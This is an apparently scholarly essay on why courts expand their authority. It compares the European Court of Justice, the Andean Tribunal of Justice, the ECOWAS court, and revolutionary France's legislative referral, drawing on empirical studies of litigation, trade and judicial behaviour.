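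Pitarakis and Tridimas (2003), in *Joint Dynamics of Legal and Economic Integration in the European Union*, examined the order of events using Granger causality, which tests whether past values of one series help predict another beyond what that series' own past can predict. They concluded that establishing the legal order "leads to deeper economic integration", with trade between members making up a larger share of the economy. Stone Sweet reasonably counts this as support for his theory, in which legal and economic integration each drive the other. But their mutual influence is very weak evidence about whether litigants or judges drove the process.

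Later work found that rulings had a smaller effect on trade. *Of courts and commerce* (Gabel, Carrubba and colleagues, 2012) compared rulings in cases the Commission brought against governments with rulings on references from national courts. Rulings in the Commission's cases had no effect on the losing country's imports from other members, while rulings on references raised those imports temporarily. *Obstructing integration* (Peritz, 2018) found that rulings against trade barriers increased trade somewhat, depending on politics in the losing country. If rulings have only modest or temporary effects on trade, reverse causation is less likely to explain the whole correlation, but the self-reinforcing loop also looks weaker.

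Dyevre and Lampach (2018), in *The origins of regional integration*, tried to isolate the effect of trade on references by using instrumental variables, which affect litigation only through their effect on trade. Trade still predicted references after they allowed for the effect of references on trade, but its influence had declined substantially over the years. They see trade as an initial catalyst rather than a constant driver. This seems the most reasonable reading of the statistics, and it fits the shift from farm products to equality and the environment.

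None of these studies tests what would happen if the judges had no wish to extend European law. In *European Integration and the Legal System*, Stone Sweet (2005) explicitly assumes that the Commission and the court work mainly to extend the scope of supranational governance and make European law more effective. In his 2010 survey, he describes a broad consensus that the court uses its powers to promote integration, and adds that research has generally supported this view. He also reports that no scholarship of note directly examines the judges' own attitudes. His European work therefore shows how demand can affect a court that already favours expansion, but it doesn't prove that a court without that preference would have followed the same path.

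### What governments asked for

When a national court refers a question to the European court, the member governments and the Commission may submit written advice, called observations, on how to answer it. Observations are useful to researchers because they record what each government wanted before the ruling. The legal scholar Eric Stein first used them systematically in 1981. He studied the early cases that established the court's constitutional doctrines and found that no government had filed observations in support of any of these rulings, and that every government had opposed at least one.

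Later studies covered whole areas of law. Stone Sweet examined the free movement of goods, partly to test Garrett's claim that the court served powerful states. Large states were sued more often and lost more often than small ones, and Germany lost more consistently than almost any other state. This makes sense if traders, the Commission and the court all cared most about opening the largest markets. Governments' observations had little effect, while the court followed the Commission's in about 90 percent of cases. Results for social policy and the environment were similar.

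The political scientist Rachel Cichowski tested whether the court deferred to governments when more was at stake. For every reference on social policy or the environment that led to a ruling between 1976 and 2003, she counted the governments that had urged the court to uphold the disputed national practice. If the court feared governments, it should have sided with them more often as their number grew. It did not do so in cases on sex equality and the environment, and often it did the opposite.

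The 90 percent figure does not by itself show that the Commission influenced the court. The Commission may have persuaded the judges, but it may also have been good at predicting their rulings. The two may also have agreed for independent reasons, because both wanted integration or because both read the law correctly. The Commission won about as often when it sued governments itself, with success rates of 90 percent in cases on goods, 97 percent in social policy and 88 percent on the environment. Those rates are weaker evidence of influence, because the Commission negotiates with a government first and has complete freedom over which cases to bring, so it can drop the ones it expects to lose.

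The observations are strong evidence against the idea that governments directed the court, but they are less helpful in separating demand from ambition. In a typical reference, a trader and the Commission asked for a broad reading while one or more governments asked for a narrow one. Because there was demand for both readings, the court had to choose, and the volume of cases can't explain the pattern of its choices.

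A 1998 book by the legal scholar Miguel Poiares Maduro describes that pattern more precisely. Maduro read every case after Cassis de Dijon in which the court weighed the right to trade against a national rule, and found that it struck down every rule that differed from those in most other member states. From the early 1980s, the judges regularly asked the Commission how other countries regulated the same matter. A German purity rule that no other country shared was therefore likely to be struck down, while a safety rule with equivalents across the Community was more likely to survive. Maduro called this "majoritarian activism". It could reflect a sincere view that a common market needs common standards, or a shrewd estimate of which rulings most governments would tolerate. Either way, the judges were doing more than responding to the cases brought to them.

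### Whether governments held the court back

Governments could still have influenced the court without directing it. Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008), in *Judicial behavior under political constraints*, argue that judges anticipate that governments might jointly change the law to override a ruling, or that the losing government might refuse to comply. They analyzed the court's rulings statistically and found that governments' preferences had a systematic and substantial effect on them.

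Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, state noncompliance, and the politics of override*, analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that the threat of override is not credible, and that disobedience leads to litigation instead of paralysing the legal system, because a government that breaks the rules gives people a reason to sue. When governments did try to nullify the effects of controversial rulings, the court continued in the same direction. Stone Sweet and Brunell wrote that their theory had won "in a landslide". In a reply the same year, *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration*, Carrubba and his colleagues reran the tests and found no support in the data for those claims.

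A simple model shows how much the first threat constrains the court. Suppose three governments must all agree to change a Community rule on a food additive, and they want limits of 20, 50 and 80 milligrams. If the court reads the existing rule as setting a limit of 70, the first two governments would like to lower it, but the third will veto any reduction. The court can choose any limit from 20 to 80 without being reversed. If it chose 90, all three would prefer 80 and could agree to change it. Tridimas and Tridimas use this kind of model to show how much freedom the court has, and that freedom grows as governments disagree more.

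The range also depends on whether the court is interpreting the treaty or an ordinary Community law. If two of the three governments could change the additive rule by majority vote, a ruling of 70 would no longer be safe from override. But a ruling on the treaty stands unless governments unanimously revise the treaty. Stone Sweet and Brunell's dismissal of the override threat is therefore more convincing for rulings based on the treaty, such as direct effect, than for interpretations of ordinary Community laws.

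The threat of disobedience is harder to measure, because the observations that governments submit to the court contain arguments as well as preferences. Suppose eight governments tell the court that a national health rule is lawful, and the court agrees. The judges may have feared that the governments would ignore a contrary ruling, or the governments' lawyers may have found a good argument, perhaps because the rule was clearly lawful. Either explanation would produce the same correlation between observations and rulings.

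The two sides disagree about how to analyse the same dataset, so it would be rash to treat the matter as settled. Their dispute is also narrower than it first appears, because even if Carrubba and his colleagues are right that governments moderated many rulings, the court could still have extended its authority greatly over forty years. Fear of governments might explain why the court went no further in a particular case, but it can't explain why the court was expanding its authority.

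### The lawyers who wrote the questions

Most of this research treats national judges as willing partners, in line with the thesis that references gave them new power. Tridimas and Tridimas express the choice as an inequality. A national judge will refer a case if:

U(E) − S > P × U(C) + (1 − P) × [U(G) − Q]

The left side is what she gets from referring. U(E) is how much she values the European court's likely answer, and S is what she loses by making the reference. The right side is what she gets from deciding alone. With probability P, her own preferred outcome survives, which she values at U(C). Otherwise, a higher national authority imposes its outcome, which she values at U(G), and she loses a further Q in reputation or career prospects.

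Suppose a national judge values her own preferred outcome at 10, the European court's at 8 and the higher court's at 2. If she decides the case alone, there is an even chance that the higher court will reverse her, and she would lose a further 2 if it did. Deciding alone is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 − 2), or 5. Referring the case to the European court is worth 8 − S, where S is the burden of referring, so she will refer it as long as S is below 3. Tridimas and Tridimas treat S as small because the European court charges nothing for its answers. They blame the lack of a price for the growing queue, which lengthened the average wait from 12 months in 1983 to more than 21 in 1998.

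Tommaso Pavone found that S could be large. He conducted 353 interviews in Italy, France and Germany for *The Ghostwriters* (2022), and many of the judges had not wanted the power that references offered. They had heavy caseloads and little training in European law, and they worked in judicial hierarchies where an unusual move could damage a career. A judge who had to learn a new body of law in her spare time might put S at 4, and in the example she would then decide the case alone.

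Lawyers made it easier for judges to refer cases. Pavone describes a small group of pioneering lawyers, many of whom had lived through the war and believed in a united Europe. They looked for clients willing to break national rules that conflicted with European law, built test cases around trivial sums, explained the law to the judge and often drafted the questions that the judge then sent under her own name. Given a finished draft, the judge in the example might put S at 1 and refer. Costa's unpaid bill fits this pattern well, since he was a lawyer himself and almost certainly wasn't worried about the three dollars.

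The lawyers sometimes worked openly. In Genoa, Italian law gave dockworkers' companies the exclusive right to unload ships. Local lawyers who thought this was strangling the port challenged it through a dispute over a delayed cargo of steel, and in 1991 the European court ruled that the monopoly broke the treaty. Pavone also describes how large corporate firms in a few wealthy cities later came to dominate the practice of European law, which left people elsewhere with little access to it.

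Other evidence supports the emphasis on lawyers. Stone Sweet credits the tenacity of the Belgian labour lawyer Éliane Vogel-Polsky for the 1976 ruling that gave direct effect to the treaty's promise of equal pay. That ruling led to a stream of further cases and helped a European women's movement develop, which in turn helped workers bring more cases. Stone Sweet and Brunell also found that the lowest national courts sent only a minority of references, although they hear most cases. If junior judges had wanted more power, we would expect them to have sent more.

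Pavone's findings have limits. Lawyers looking back on successful careers may exaggerate their own part, and judges may remember being busy more easily than being ambitious. The three countries all have career judges who depend on their superiors for promotion, so the Netherlands, where Van Gend en Loos began, and Britain, with its many equality cases, might look different. The inequality also fits Grisel's point that cajoling alone was not enough, because lowering S makes no difference to a judge who does not value the European court's answer.

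Pavone's book changes the demand account more than it weakens it. In Stone Sweet and Brunell's theory, trade produces disputes, and disputes lead almost automatically to references to the Court. Tridimas and Tridimas had already criticised this as an "organic" view that leaves out the judges. Pavone shows that someone also had to turn a trader's grievance into a legal question, and that the people who did so often had their own aims.

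### When the Commission stopped suing

If demand sustains a court's authority, that authority should weaken when demand drops sharply. Something like such a drop happened after 2004. In the 2000s the Commission took governments to the court between 150 and 200 times a year, according to Stone Sweet. R. Daniel Kelemen and Pavone reported in 2023 that such cases fell by 87 percent between 2004 and 2018. They found no sign that governments had started to behave better. They argue that the Commission's leaders chose dialogue because they needed governments' support for new legislation and feared that lawsuits were losing them that support.

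This is an example of how litigants can limit a court. The judges kept all their powers but had no say in the decision. In Commission cases, the court can fine a government that ignores a ruling, but only if the Commission brings the matter back. Breaches that harm nobody with the money or motive to sue became less likely to reach the court.

It is a poor test of what happens when total demand falls, however, because total demand rose. National courts sent 249 references in 2004 and 568 in 2018. Some of the increase came from the Union's growth from 15 members at the start of 2004 to 28. In 2024 the court received 920 new cases, of which 573 were references. It had so much work that it had asked to transfer references on technical subjects such as customs and value added tax to the Union's lower court, which began taking them that year. A court that wanted to decide as many questions as possible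 would not have asked for this, though one that wanted to concentrate on the important questions might have.

The judges did not become noticeably more timid as the Commission brought fewer cases. In 2018 they answered a reference from Portugal, where an association of judges had challenged a temporary pay cut. The court upheld the cut, but it also announced that the treaty requires every member state to protect the independence of any court that may have to rule on European law. This went well beyond what the pay dispute required. At the time, Poland's government was bringing the country's judges under political control. Later that year the Commission relied on the same principle to sue Poland over a law that forced Supreme Court judges into early retirement, and in 2019 it won.

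## The Andean Tribunal: the same design, many cases, little expansion

The European court had judges who favoured integration, lawyers who brought them test cases and fast-growing trade, so its history can't show what would have happened without one of them. The Andean Tribunal of Justice had almost the same formal powers and a similar number of cases, but much less organised support.

Alter and Helfer treat the two courts as a natural experiment on whether judges' ambition comes from nature or nurture. If all judges seek power by nature, the two courts should behave alike. The nurture view is that judges mostly apply the law narrowly unless people around them encourage them to go further.

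### What the Andean states copied

Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru signed the Cartagena Agreement in 1969 to build a common market. They copied Europe's institutions but left out the court. *Legal Integration in the Andes* (Alter and Helfer 2011) traces the court's later creation to lawsuits in the 1970s, when opponents of the market's strict rules on foreign investment asked Colombian courts whether those rules overrode national law. The tribunal opened in 1984 and began hearing cases in 1987.

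As in Europe, national judges can send the tribunal preliminary references, and a regional secretariat can sue a government that breaks the rules. The founders knew how far the European court had expanded its authority. They assumed the tribunal would adopt direct effect and supremacy, but they tried to prevent further expansion. They barred private parties from suing a government for breaking Andean law, and they barred the tribunal from considering the facts of the cases national judges referred. In 1996 the governments relaxed both restrictions. If the secretariat refuses to sue a government, a private party can now sue it directly, which European law does not allow.

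| | European court, 1960–85 | Andean Tribunal, 1984–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rulings | 1,808 | 1,338 |
| Rulings on breaches by governments | 305 | 85 |
| Average per year | 86.1 | 71.5 |
| Judges' terms | Six years, renewable repeatedly | Six years, renewable once |
| Changing the court's powers | All member states must agree | All member states must agree |

The Andean average seems to cover only the twenty or so years when the tribunal was issuing rulings. Over all 24 years, the average would be about 59.

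Alter, Helfer and a colleague coded all 1,338 preliminary rulings on the Andean Community's website and closely read those that broke new legal ground. They also interviewed more than forty lawyers, judges and officials in Peru, Ecuador and Colombia. The coding is a reliable record of what the cases were about, but whether a ruling was bold or cautious is their own interpretation. They couldn't repeat the European studies of governments' observations because Andean governments rarely submit any.

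### Invitations the tribunal declined

The first case came from Germán Cavelier, who had been a senior official in Colombia's foreign ministry when the states negotiated the agreement. According to lawyers at his firm, he saw the tribunal as a way to strengthen international law. The tribunal used the case to declare Andean law supreme over national law, although the two did not conflict in that dispute. This was not especially bold, since the tribunal could cite a 1980 declaration in which the governments had accepted the principle.

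The Reynolds Aluminum dispute was a better test, because it closely resembled Van Gend en Loos. The tribunal dismissed it in 1987, when private parties had no right to sue, but it returned in 1990 as a preliminary reference. The plaintiff argued that the Cartagena Agreement barred new Colombian duties on imports from Venezuela. Colombia replied that the governments had in effect amended the treaty by later adopting a Free Trade Programme, which let each of them list products to exempt. The tribunal agreed and left governments free to set duties on anything they had listed.

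In a later round of the dispute, the tribunal had to say which of three sets of rules applied. One set gave governments complete control over the products it covered. The tribunal explained all three and left the choice to the national court.

The law accounts for some of this caution. The agreement allowed lists of exceptions, and the tribunal was not supposed to examine the facts. Alter and Helfer also suggest that the judges hesitated to upset a compromise that predated the court. Governments had agreed to open their markets in return for new regional industries, most of which never came. Even so, the tribunal could have set limits on which exceptions were valid and let national judges apply them, which would have kept it involved in policing free trade.

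The Colombian alcohol monopoly raised the question of what national judges should do when their own law conflicts with Andean law. Ecuador complained in 1991 that Colombian municipalities discriminated against its drinks, and Venezuela made a similar complaint in 1996. The regional authorities ordered Colombia to fix the problem, and when Colombia ignored the order, the secretariat sued. Meanwhile a private citizen asked Colombia's Constitutional Court to review the monopoly, and in May 1998 the court declined to enforce the regional order.

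Six months later, the tribunal found the monopoly lawful but the municipalities' practices unlawful. The same citizen then went to another high court, the Council of State, which referred the case to the tribunal. The tribunal repeated that Colombia had to change its practices, but it did not tell the Colombian judges to set them aside, which the European court would have done. The citizen lost, and Colombia was still breaking Andean law when Alter and Helfer wrote in 2010.

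In 2003 a former lawyer for the secretariat brought a case about pesticides, hoping the tribunal would push Colombia to protect people better. The tribunal only described the registration procedures that Andean law required.

By then the tribunal could examine facts when it needed them to interpret the law, but Alter and Helfer found only one preliminary ruling up to 2007 that did so in any depth. If the original restrictions had been holding ambitious judges back, their rulings should have changed more after 1996. This is some of the best evidence against the view that a court's design explains its behaviour, because the design changed while the region and many of the cases stayed much the same.

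### Boldness over patents

The tribunal was much less timid about intellectual property. Under pressure from the American drug industry, Ecuador had signed a treaty with the United States to protect medicines that were already in development before Andean law recognised patents on medicines. Ecuador relied on a clause in Andean law that expressly allowed members to "strengthen" intellectual property rights through their own laws or through treaties. In 1996 the tribunal ruled that members could add to the Andean rules but not contradict them, even through a treaty with an outside country. This comes close to expansive interpretation, since the tribunal took away a freedom that the text appeared to give.

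In 2001 the tribunal considered second-use patents, which protect a new use of a known drug. Foreign drug companies wanted these patents, and the argument for them was that the WTO's agreement on intellectual property required them. The tribunal held that Andean law prevailed even over WTO treaties. Alter and Helfer think this ruling was arguably bolder than anything the European court had said on the subject.

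Both rulings came in suits over governments' breaches of Andean law. The far more numerous references from national courts mostly led to narrow, technical answers, such as whether two trademarks were confusingly similar. The growth in the number of cases therefore doesn't explain the boldest rulings very well.

### Why patent offices became allies

Alter and Helfer attribute the difference to compliance constituencies, the people inside a state who press its government to obey a court. They argue that judges rule more boldly when they expect this pressure. Europe had associations of pro-integration lawyers and, in time, many cooperative national judges. In the Andes, the agencies that register patents and trademarks were the only strong constituency.

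Governments reorganised these agencies in the early 1990s as part of free-market reforms. Registration fees funded the agencies and gave them some independence, and they hired lawyers trained in Europe and the United States. The Andean states had just adopted detailed but sometimes unclear rules on patents and trademarks, and few local judges or professors understood them. An examiner who had to decide whether two medicines had confusingly similar names could ask the tribunal for a rule to use in later applications.

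The agencies encouraged references to the tribunal and applied its answers. Of the 1,338 preliminary rulings, 1,285 began as challenges to an agency's decision on an application. The agencies also shared information with one another and influenced the legislation and the tribunal's doctrines. *Legitimacy and Lawmaking* (Helfer and Alter, 2013) describes disputes in which national officials followed government decrees that conflicted with Andean rules until the tribunal ordered the agencies to comply with those rules. The rulings thus helped member states resist foreign governments that wanted stronger patent protection.

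On other subjects the tribunal had few allies. *The Andean Tribunal of Justice and its Interlocutors* (Helfer and Alter, 2009) found that national judges were mostly passive and did not send it provocative questions. Some changed posts often and tended to repeat what their predecessors had done. A regional lawyers' organisation that might have supported the tribunal was more concerned with dictatorship and human rights, and saw Andean integration as one economic arrangement among many.

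The explanation is plausible, but in the 1990s the Andean states' agencies grew stronger, their law became more detailed, and patent and trademark disputes became more common, all at the same time. Comparing patents with tariffs is a better test than comparing two continents, because the judges and the court's design stay the same. But it still can't separate the effect of the agencies' support from the effect of clearer rules.

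### Necessary, perhaps, but not sufficient

Alter and Helfer need examples of judges who wanted more power and still did not expand the law to show that power-seeking is not sufficient for expansion, though it may be necessary. Nobody measured how much power the Andean judges wanted. At least one, Gallo Pico Mantilla of Ecuador, was committed to integration, but he may have cared about the common market without wanting a larger role for himself.

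Either the Andean judges wanted power and wanting it was not enough, or they did not want it, in which case not all judges seek power by nature. Both possibilities count against the nature view, but only the first supports Alter and Helfer's conclusion.

A defender of the nature view might answer that ambitious judges would have been cautious too. A ruling that everybody ignores adds nothing to a court's power, and the Colombian courts had given the tribunal good reason to expect to be ignored. The defender can then keep the assumption that judges seek power, but must concede that the people around a court determine how its judges act on that ambition.

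The comparison leaves open whether strong enough demand could widen the authority of an adjudicator with no ambition to expand it. Testing this would require a court that expanded its treaty even though its judges did not want to, and Alter and Helfer do not claim to have found one.

### Demand was not equal

Only 35 of the 1,338 preliminary rulings, fewer than two a year, concerned anything other than intellectual property. In Europe, by contrast, many early references concerned farming or trade in goods. The two courts were about equally busy, but the Andean judges had far fewer opportunities to build a common market through their rulings.

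One reason was that the Andean countries traded little with each other. An exporter who sells almost everything to the United States has little reason to spend money challenging a neighbour's tariff. Trade among the Andean countries began at about 3 percent of their total trade and peaked at about 10 percent in 2002. In the European Community, France, Italy and Germany each did between 23.7 and 27.5 percent of their trade with other members in 1958, and by 1972 the range for all members was 40 to 60 percent.

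In 2010 Alter and Helfer considered trade an implausible explanation for the difference, because European governments in the 1960s did not clearly regard integration as vital to their economies either. By 2013 they gave trade more weight. They attributed the tribunal's reticence to a lack of political and legal support, which they linked to weak local demand for integration, and they linked that weak demand to how little the Andean countries traded with one another. This explanation is much closer to the demand account than their earlier one.

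Andean law also gave litigants fewer and weaker grounds for bringing cases. Europe's common rules on farming and on social security for migrant workers produced many cases, but the Andean states had no equivalent rules. Some Andean rules contained large loopholes. One required governments to give telephone companies access to scarce radio frequencies, but "without prejudice" to national provisions, so governments could still favour well-connected local firms.

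The tribunal itself linked its boldness to the amount of legislation. In a 1996 case about an international patent treaty, it reasoned that the more detailed the common rules on a subject were, the more authority the states had transferred. It later applied similar reasoning to tariffs. In 2005, after the secretariat had rejected a Colombian tariff, the tribunal told a national court that it had to reject the tariff too. No patent office was involved, so detailed law explains this ruling better than compliance constituencies do.

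The tribunal's refusals may also have reduced demand. Suppose an importer could recover $10,000 in duties by bringing a case that costs $2,000. With an even chance of winning, she can expect to gain $3,000, so she sues. If earlier refusals cut her chance to one in ten, she can expect to lose $1,000, so she does not sue. A researcher who later counted cases would find little demand for free trade, partly because of the judges' refusals.

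Alter and Helfer describe such a vicious circle, and the lawyers they interviewed doubted that either national judges or the tribunal would welcome creative arguments. The judges might also have refused bold readings because they had noticed early on that few people wanted integration. The order of events helps somewhat in separating these explanations, since the tribunal turned down the aluminium plaintiff in its first years, before it had much of a record to discourage anyone.

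Although the two courts shared a design, the Andean judges probably had a smaller zone of discretion than their European counterparts. Both courts' founding treaties required every member to agree to an amendment, but agreement was easier to reach in the Andean Community, which had fewer members and powerful presidents who could usually secure ratification at home. Andean governments had also shown that they might leave. Chile withdrew in 1976 and Venezuela in 2006, although neither left because of the tribunal.

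### A West African court that asked for more power

What the Andean judges wanted is mostly guesswork, but the judges on the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) made their wishes public. Fifteen countries founded ECOWAS in 1975, and the court's first judges took office in 2001. In *A New International Human Rights Court for West Africa*, Alter, Helfer and McAllister recount that the court had no cases for nearly three years. Only governments and ECOWAS institutions could bring them, and West African governments did not want to sue one another.

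In 2003 a Nigerian trader, Olajide Afolabi, filed the first suit before the ECOWAS court. He had agreed to buy goods in Benin but could not complete the deal because Nigeria had closed the border, despite ECOWAS rules on free movement. The court's protocol allowed a state to sue another state on behalf of its nationals. Afolabi argued that this did not exclude suits by individuals, and that Nigeria could not be expected to represent him in a suit against itself.

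The judges dismissed the case in April 2004. They admitted that the result might seem harsh, but held that the protocol was clear and that only the governments could change it. They also said they did not want to follow the European court's "activist" judges, and mentioned the criticism those judges had attracted.

On the same day, the court issued a press release urging governments to let individuals sue. The judges handed out a booklet about the case and spent the next few months promoting reform in meetings and interviews. Bar associations, human rights groups and officials of the ECOWAS secretariat joined the campaign. One of the officials described the court as a "huge body with nothing to do". In January 2005 the governments gave the court jurisdiction over human rights violations in any member state. Victims could bring cases there without trying their national courts first.

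These judges looked for more work, as the ambition account predicts. But they asked the governments for it and refused to take it by interpretation, even when a sympathetic litigant gave them the chance. This is better evidence than the Andean case that ambition is not sufficient, because the judges' wish for a larger role is on record. Their motives are less clear. They may have wanted to save an idle court, and their jobs with it, or to help traders like Afolabi.

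The reform did not help Afolabi's fellow traders. The judges seem to have wanted individuals to have access to the court in both economic and human rights cases, but the new protocol covered only human rights. Human rights groups had organised across the region and won the right to take part in ECOWAS meetings, while traders had no comparable campaign. Organised demand helped determine which new powers the court received. By March 2012 the court had issued 45 final judgments and 47 interim rulings, most of them about human rights.

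Much of this account comes from interviews with participants. In an online discussion of their article, Alter, Helfer and McAllister warned that the reform was recent and still contested, which may have influenced what people told them.

The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community claimed a similar power. It began hearing human rights cases in 2007 without an express mandate, and ruled against Zimbabwe's seizure of land from white farmers. Governments suspended the tribunal in 2011 and adopted a protocol the next year that removed private parties' access to it.

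Asking for permission does not always keep a court safe. Gambia tried to narrow the ECOWAS court's jurisdiction after losing cases about torture, although the governments had plainly authorised the court to hear such cases, and Nigeria ignored several rulings. Helfer and Alter suggest that governments attack courts because of the harm rulings do them at home, whether or not the rulings stretch the law. They present this as a conjecture, and three or four courts are too few to test it.

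### The Andean record since 2007

The Andean Tribunal had made 2,197 binding rulings by the end of 2011 (Alter, Helfer and Saldías 2012, *Transplanting the European Court of Justice*). Among international courts, only the European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights had made more.

The tribunal has also been bolder about who may send it questions. According to the legal scholar Sasaki Otani, it read the term "national judge" broadly, to include administrative agencies and arbitrators. That reading widens the tribunal's reach and lets more people bring it questions, much as the European court's early doctrines did. It also fits the constituency explanation, because it brings in agencies like those that already relied on the tribunal.

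In March 2023 the Tribunal de Justicia de la Comunidad Andina (2023) announced that national judges whose decisions nobody can appeal no longer had to refer a case that turned on an Andean rule if the tribunal had already interpreted that rule. These judges had previously been obliged to refer every such case, and a court eager for cases would be unlikely to relax that obligation. That July the tribunal adopted a guide for agencies and courts that apply its earlier answers themselves, and its *La implementación del acto aclarado en la Comunidad Andina* describes training teams of officials to follow the guide's four steps.

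If the change works, the tribunal should receive fewer cases without necessarily losing influence. A trademark ruling that once answered one judge's question can now settle hundreds of later applications without another reference. The tribunal has exchanged repetitive work for stronger precedent, so the number of cases is an even poorer measure of its authority.

Trade disputes still depend heavily on politics. In early 2026 Ecuador began charging a "security fee" on Colombian goods. Colombia responded with tariffs and announced a complaint to the Andean Community. Ecuador collected $149.4 million in four months and dropped the fee on 1 June after its president reached a deal with a Colombian presidential candidate (Briceño 2026, *Ecuador recaudó $149,4 millones con la "tasa de seguridad" a Colombia*). Ecuador refused to refund the money.

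Colombia then repealed its own 30 percent tariffs. *Ministerio de Comercio derogó aranceles de 30% a productos del Ecuador* (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026) presents both governments as having followed the Andean Community's order, but the political deal explains Ecuador's decision at least as well. On 25 June, more than three weeks after Ecuador had stopped charging the fee, the Community rejected Ecuador's appeals and confirmed that the fee had broken the Cartagena Agreement (Briceño, 2026, *CAN ratifica que Ecuador violó el Acuerdo de Cartagena*).

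## Forbidding judges to fill gaps: the French experiment

The Andean governments tried to restrain their tribunal by keeping the facts of cases away from it. In 1790 the French National Assembly went much further and tried to stop judges from interpreting laws. A judge who did not know what a law meant was supposed to ask the legislature.

The deputies remembered the parlements, the high courts of the old monarchy, which had issued general rules of their own and resisted the king. Many also believed that a well-written law needed no interpretation. Montesquieu had described judges as the mouth that pronounces the words of the law, and Voltaire thought that interpreting a law nearly always corrupted it. Asking the lawmaker was already an old idea. Belleau explains in *Pouvoir judiciaire et codification* (1997) that in 1667 Louis XIV forbade his courts to interpret his ordinances and ordered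 them to ask him what he had meant.

Robespierre defended the ban with an early version of the ambition account. He warned that a high court, like any institution, would develop its own will and interests, and he wanted the legislature to review judgments itself. DIKÈ's *Histoire des justices en Europe* (2017), a collection on supreme courts, quotes his demand that the French drop the word "jurisprudence" (case law) from their language. The Assembly created a separate court anyway, but it shared his suspicion of judges.

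### How referral worked

The judiciary law of August 1790 barred courts from making general rules and required them to turn to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary "to interpret a law or to make a new one". This procedure, the *référé législatif* (legislative referral), was optional in this first form because judges decided whether they were in doubt. The law left unclear whether they could still interpret a statute to decide the case in front of them, and many judges assumed that they could not.

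A judge who chose to refer a question sent it to the minister of justice, who was supposed to pass it to the legislature. The deputies could then give it to a committee, which would study it and, if necessary, draft a decree for them to vote on.

The second form was compulsory and began with a disagreement between courts. The new Tribunal of Cassation could annul a judgment that contradicted the text of a law, but it could not decide the case itself. If the tribunal annulled two courts' judgments in the same case and a third court ruled the same way as the first two, the tribunal could not hear the question again until the legislature had passed a decree declaring what the law meant. The king had to approve the decree, and the tribunal then had to follow it. This rule appears in the Archives parlementaires, the printed record of the debates, under 19 November 1790.

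The tribunal also annulled judgments in which judges had gone beyond their role, and the minister of justice could report such judges to it. Halpérin (2014), in *Le pouvoir exécutif et la Justice en France*, counts 31 annulments on this ground in 1791–92 and 40 the following year, more than 40 percent of all the judgments the tribunal annulled.

The 1790 law banned judges from making general rules, but it also required them to give reasons for their decisions. In Stone Sweet's model, precedent develops from such reasons.

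### Who answered the questions

Halpérin concludes that referral did not work well. Judges sent many questions, but the minister set up a Council of Justice to answer them. Private newspapers such as the *Gazette des Tribunaux* printed the answers, and Halpérin thinks these answers very probably helped judges, including those of the Tribunal of Cassation, settle points of interpretation. The Assembly had tried to keep the power to interpret the law from the courts, and part of that power had gone to the executive.

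After the monarchy fell in 1792, the Committee of Legislation received many questions. Its members were deputies who had no authority to decide anything, but they answered anyway. D'Andlau (2020), in *Le Comité de législation*, found that they repeatedly used the same formula in their letters, explaining that the committee could not give a decision and then offering the "individual opinion" of some of its members. In June 1793 the mayor of Paris asked whether a man could marry his late wife's illegitimate daughter. The committee said no, citing principle, morality and the text of the law.

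Jean-Jacques de Cambacérès, who led the committee, explained the practice in his memoirs. Committees of the previous legislature had left such requests unanswered, and he persuaded his colleagues that silence might amount to a denial of justice. He added that he owed much of his influence in the assembly to the many opinions that carried his name. Politicians often exaggerate in their memoirs, but his account describes how someone without formal authority can gain it by answering questions that nobody else will answer.

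The committee's staff grew from 16 clerks in the summer of 1794 to 171 by early 1795, although by then the committee also supervised local government and worked on a civil code. Besides explaining laws, the legislature passed about 200 decrees annulling court decisions between 1792 and 1795, by Halpérin's count.

Formal answers could come very late. In January 1794 the legislature passed an inheritance law that imposed equal shares among heirs. *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot*, a report of nearly forty pages, responded to a referral from the Tribunal of Cassation about what several of the law's articles meant. Jacqueminot presented it to the lower house more than three and a half years after the law had passed. The referral was not pending for all of that time, but families had been dividing estates under the law in the meantime.

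Such a system can easily fall behind. To use invented figures, if judges sent 30 questions a month and the legislature answered 20, then 240 questions would be waiting after two years, and a judge who sent a new one would wait a year for a reply. The legislature could catch up if each answer prevented enough later questions, but on the demand account, answers also raise new questions.

Even if the deputies had answered quickly, problems would have remained. A decree that declares what a law has always meant applies to the dispute that prompted it, so the brothers would learn the rule only after they had quarrelled over the farm, just as they would if a judge had made it. The deputies might also know which brother would benefit.

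Members of the Committee of Legislation, who received the questions, soon complained that judges consulted them too often, and urged them to absorb the spirit of the law and decide for themselves. The Assembly had created the Tribunal of Cassation partly to stop judges from interpreting laws, but within about five years the tribunal was punishing them for refusing to. After 1795 it held that judges could ask the legislature about a law in general but not about how to apply it to a particular case, and that a judge who suspended a case to wait for an answer was committing a denial of justice.

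### The duty to decide

In 1801 the government sent a draft civil code to the appeal courts for comment. Its four drafters wanted judges to interpret the law, and they called requiring judges to turn to the legislature "the most disastrous of principles". They thought a judge's discretion was less dangerous than a legislature's, because higher courts could reverse a judge and the state could prosecute him, but nobody could hold the legislature to account.

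Many of the judges disagreed. The court at Lyon thought a judge should be the "slave of the law" and wanted to keep referral, which it expected to be rare once the code had covered all known law. The court at Rouen proposed that the government collect every judgment based on equity and ask for a new law whenever the judgments diverged. The judges' comments on the rest of the code were just as cautious. *Juge et partie* (Desrayaud, 2019) gives the example of a draft article that protected "septuagenarians, married women and girls" from imprisonment for debt. One court warned that judges could not extend it to widows unless the drafters mentioned them.

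The drafters cut their introductory book from 39 articles to six, largely because of such criticism, but they kept the duty to judge. Under article 4 of the Civil Code of 1804, the state may prosecute a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case.

A judge therefore had to fill the gap, but only for the parties in front of him. If the code said nothing about widows, he had to decide whether the widow before him went to prison, but Article 5 barred him from announcing a rule for all widows. Other people could still read his reasons, because publishers such as Sirey and Dalloz sold collections of judgments, and lawyers cited them. At first they gave weight mainly to a long series of similar rulings, and Dalloz still doubted in 1827 that one judgment could settle a question. But Sirey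 had already written in 1819 that the Court of Cassation, as the tribunal was now called, could establish a "practical law" based on the legislature's presumed intentions.

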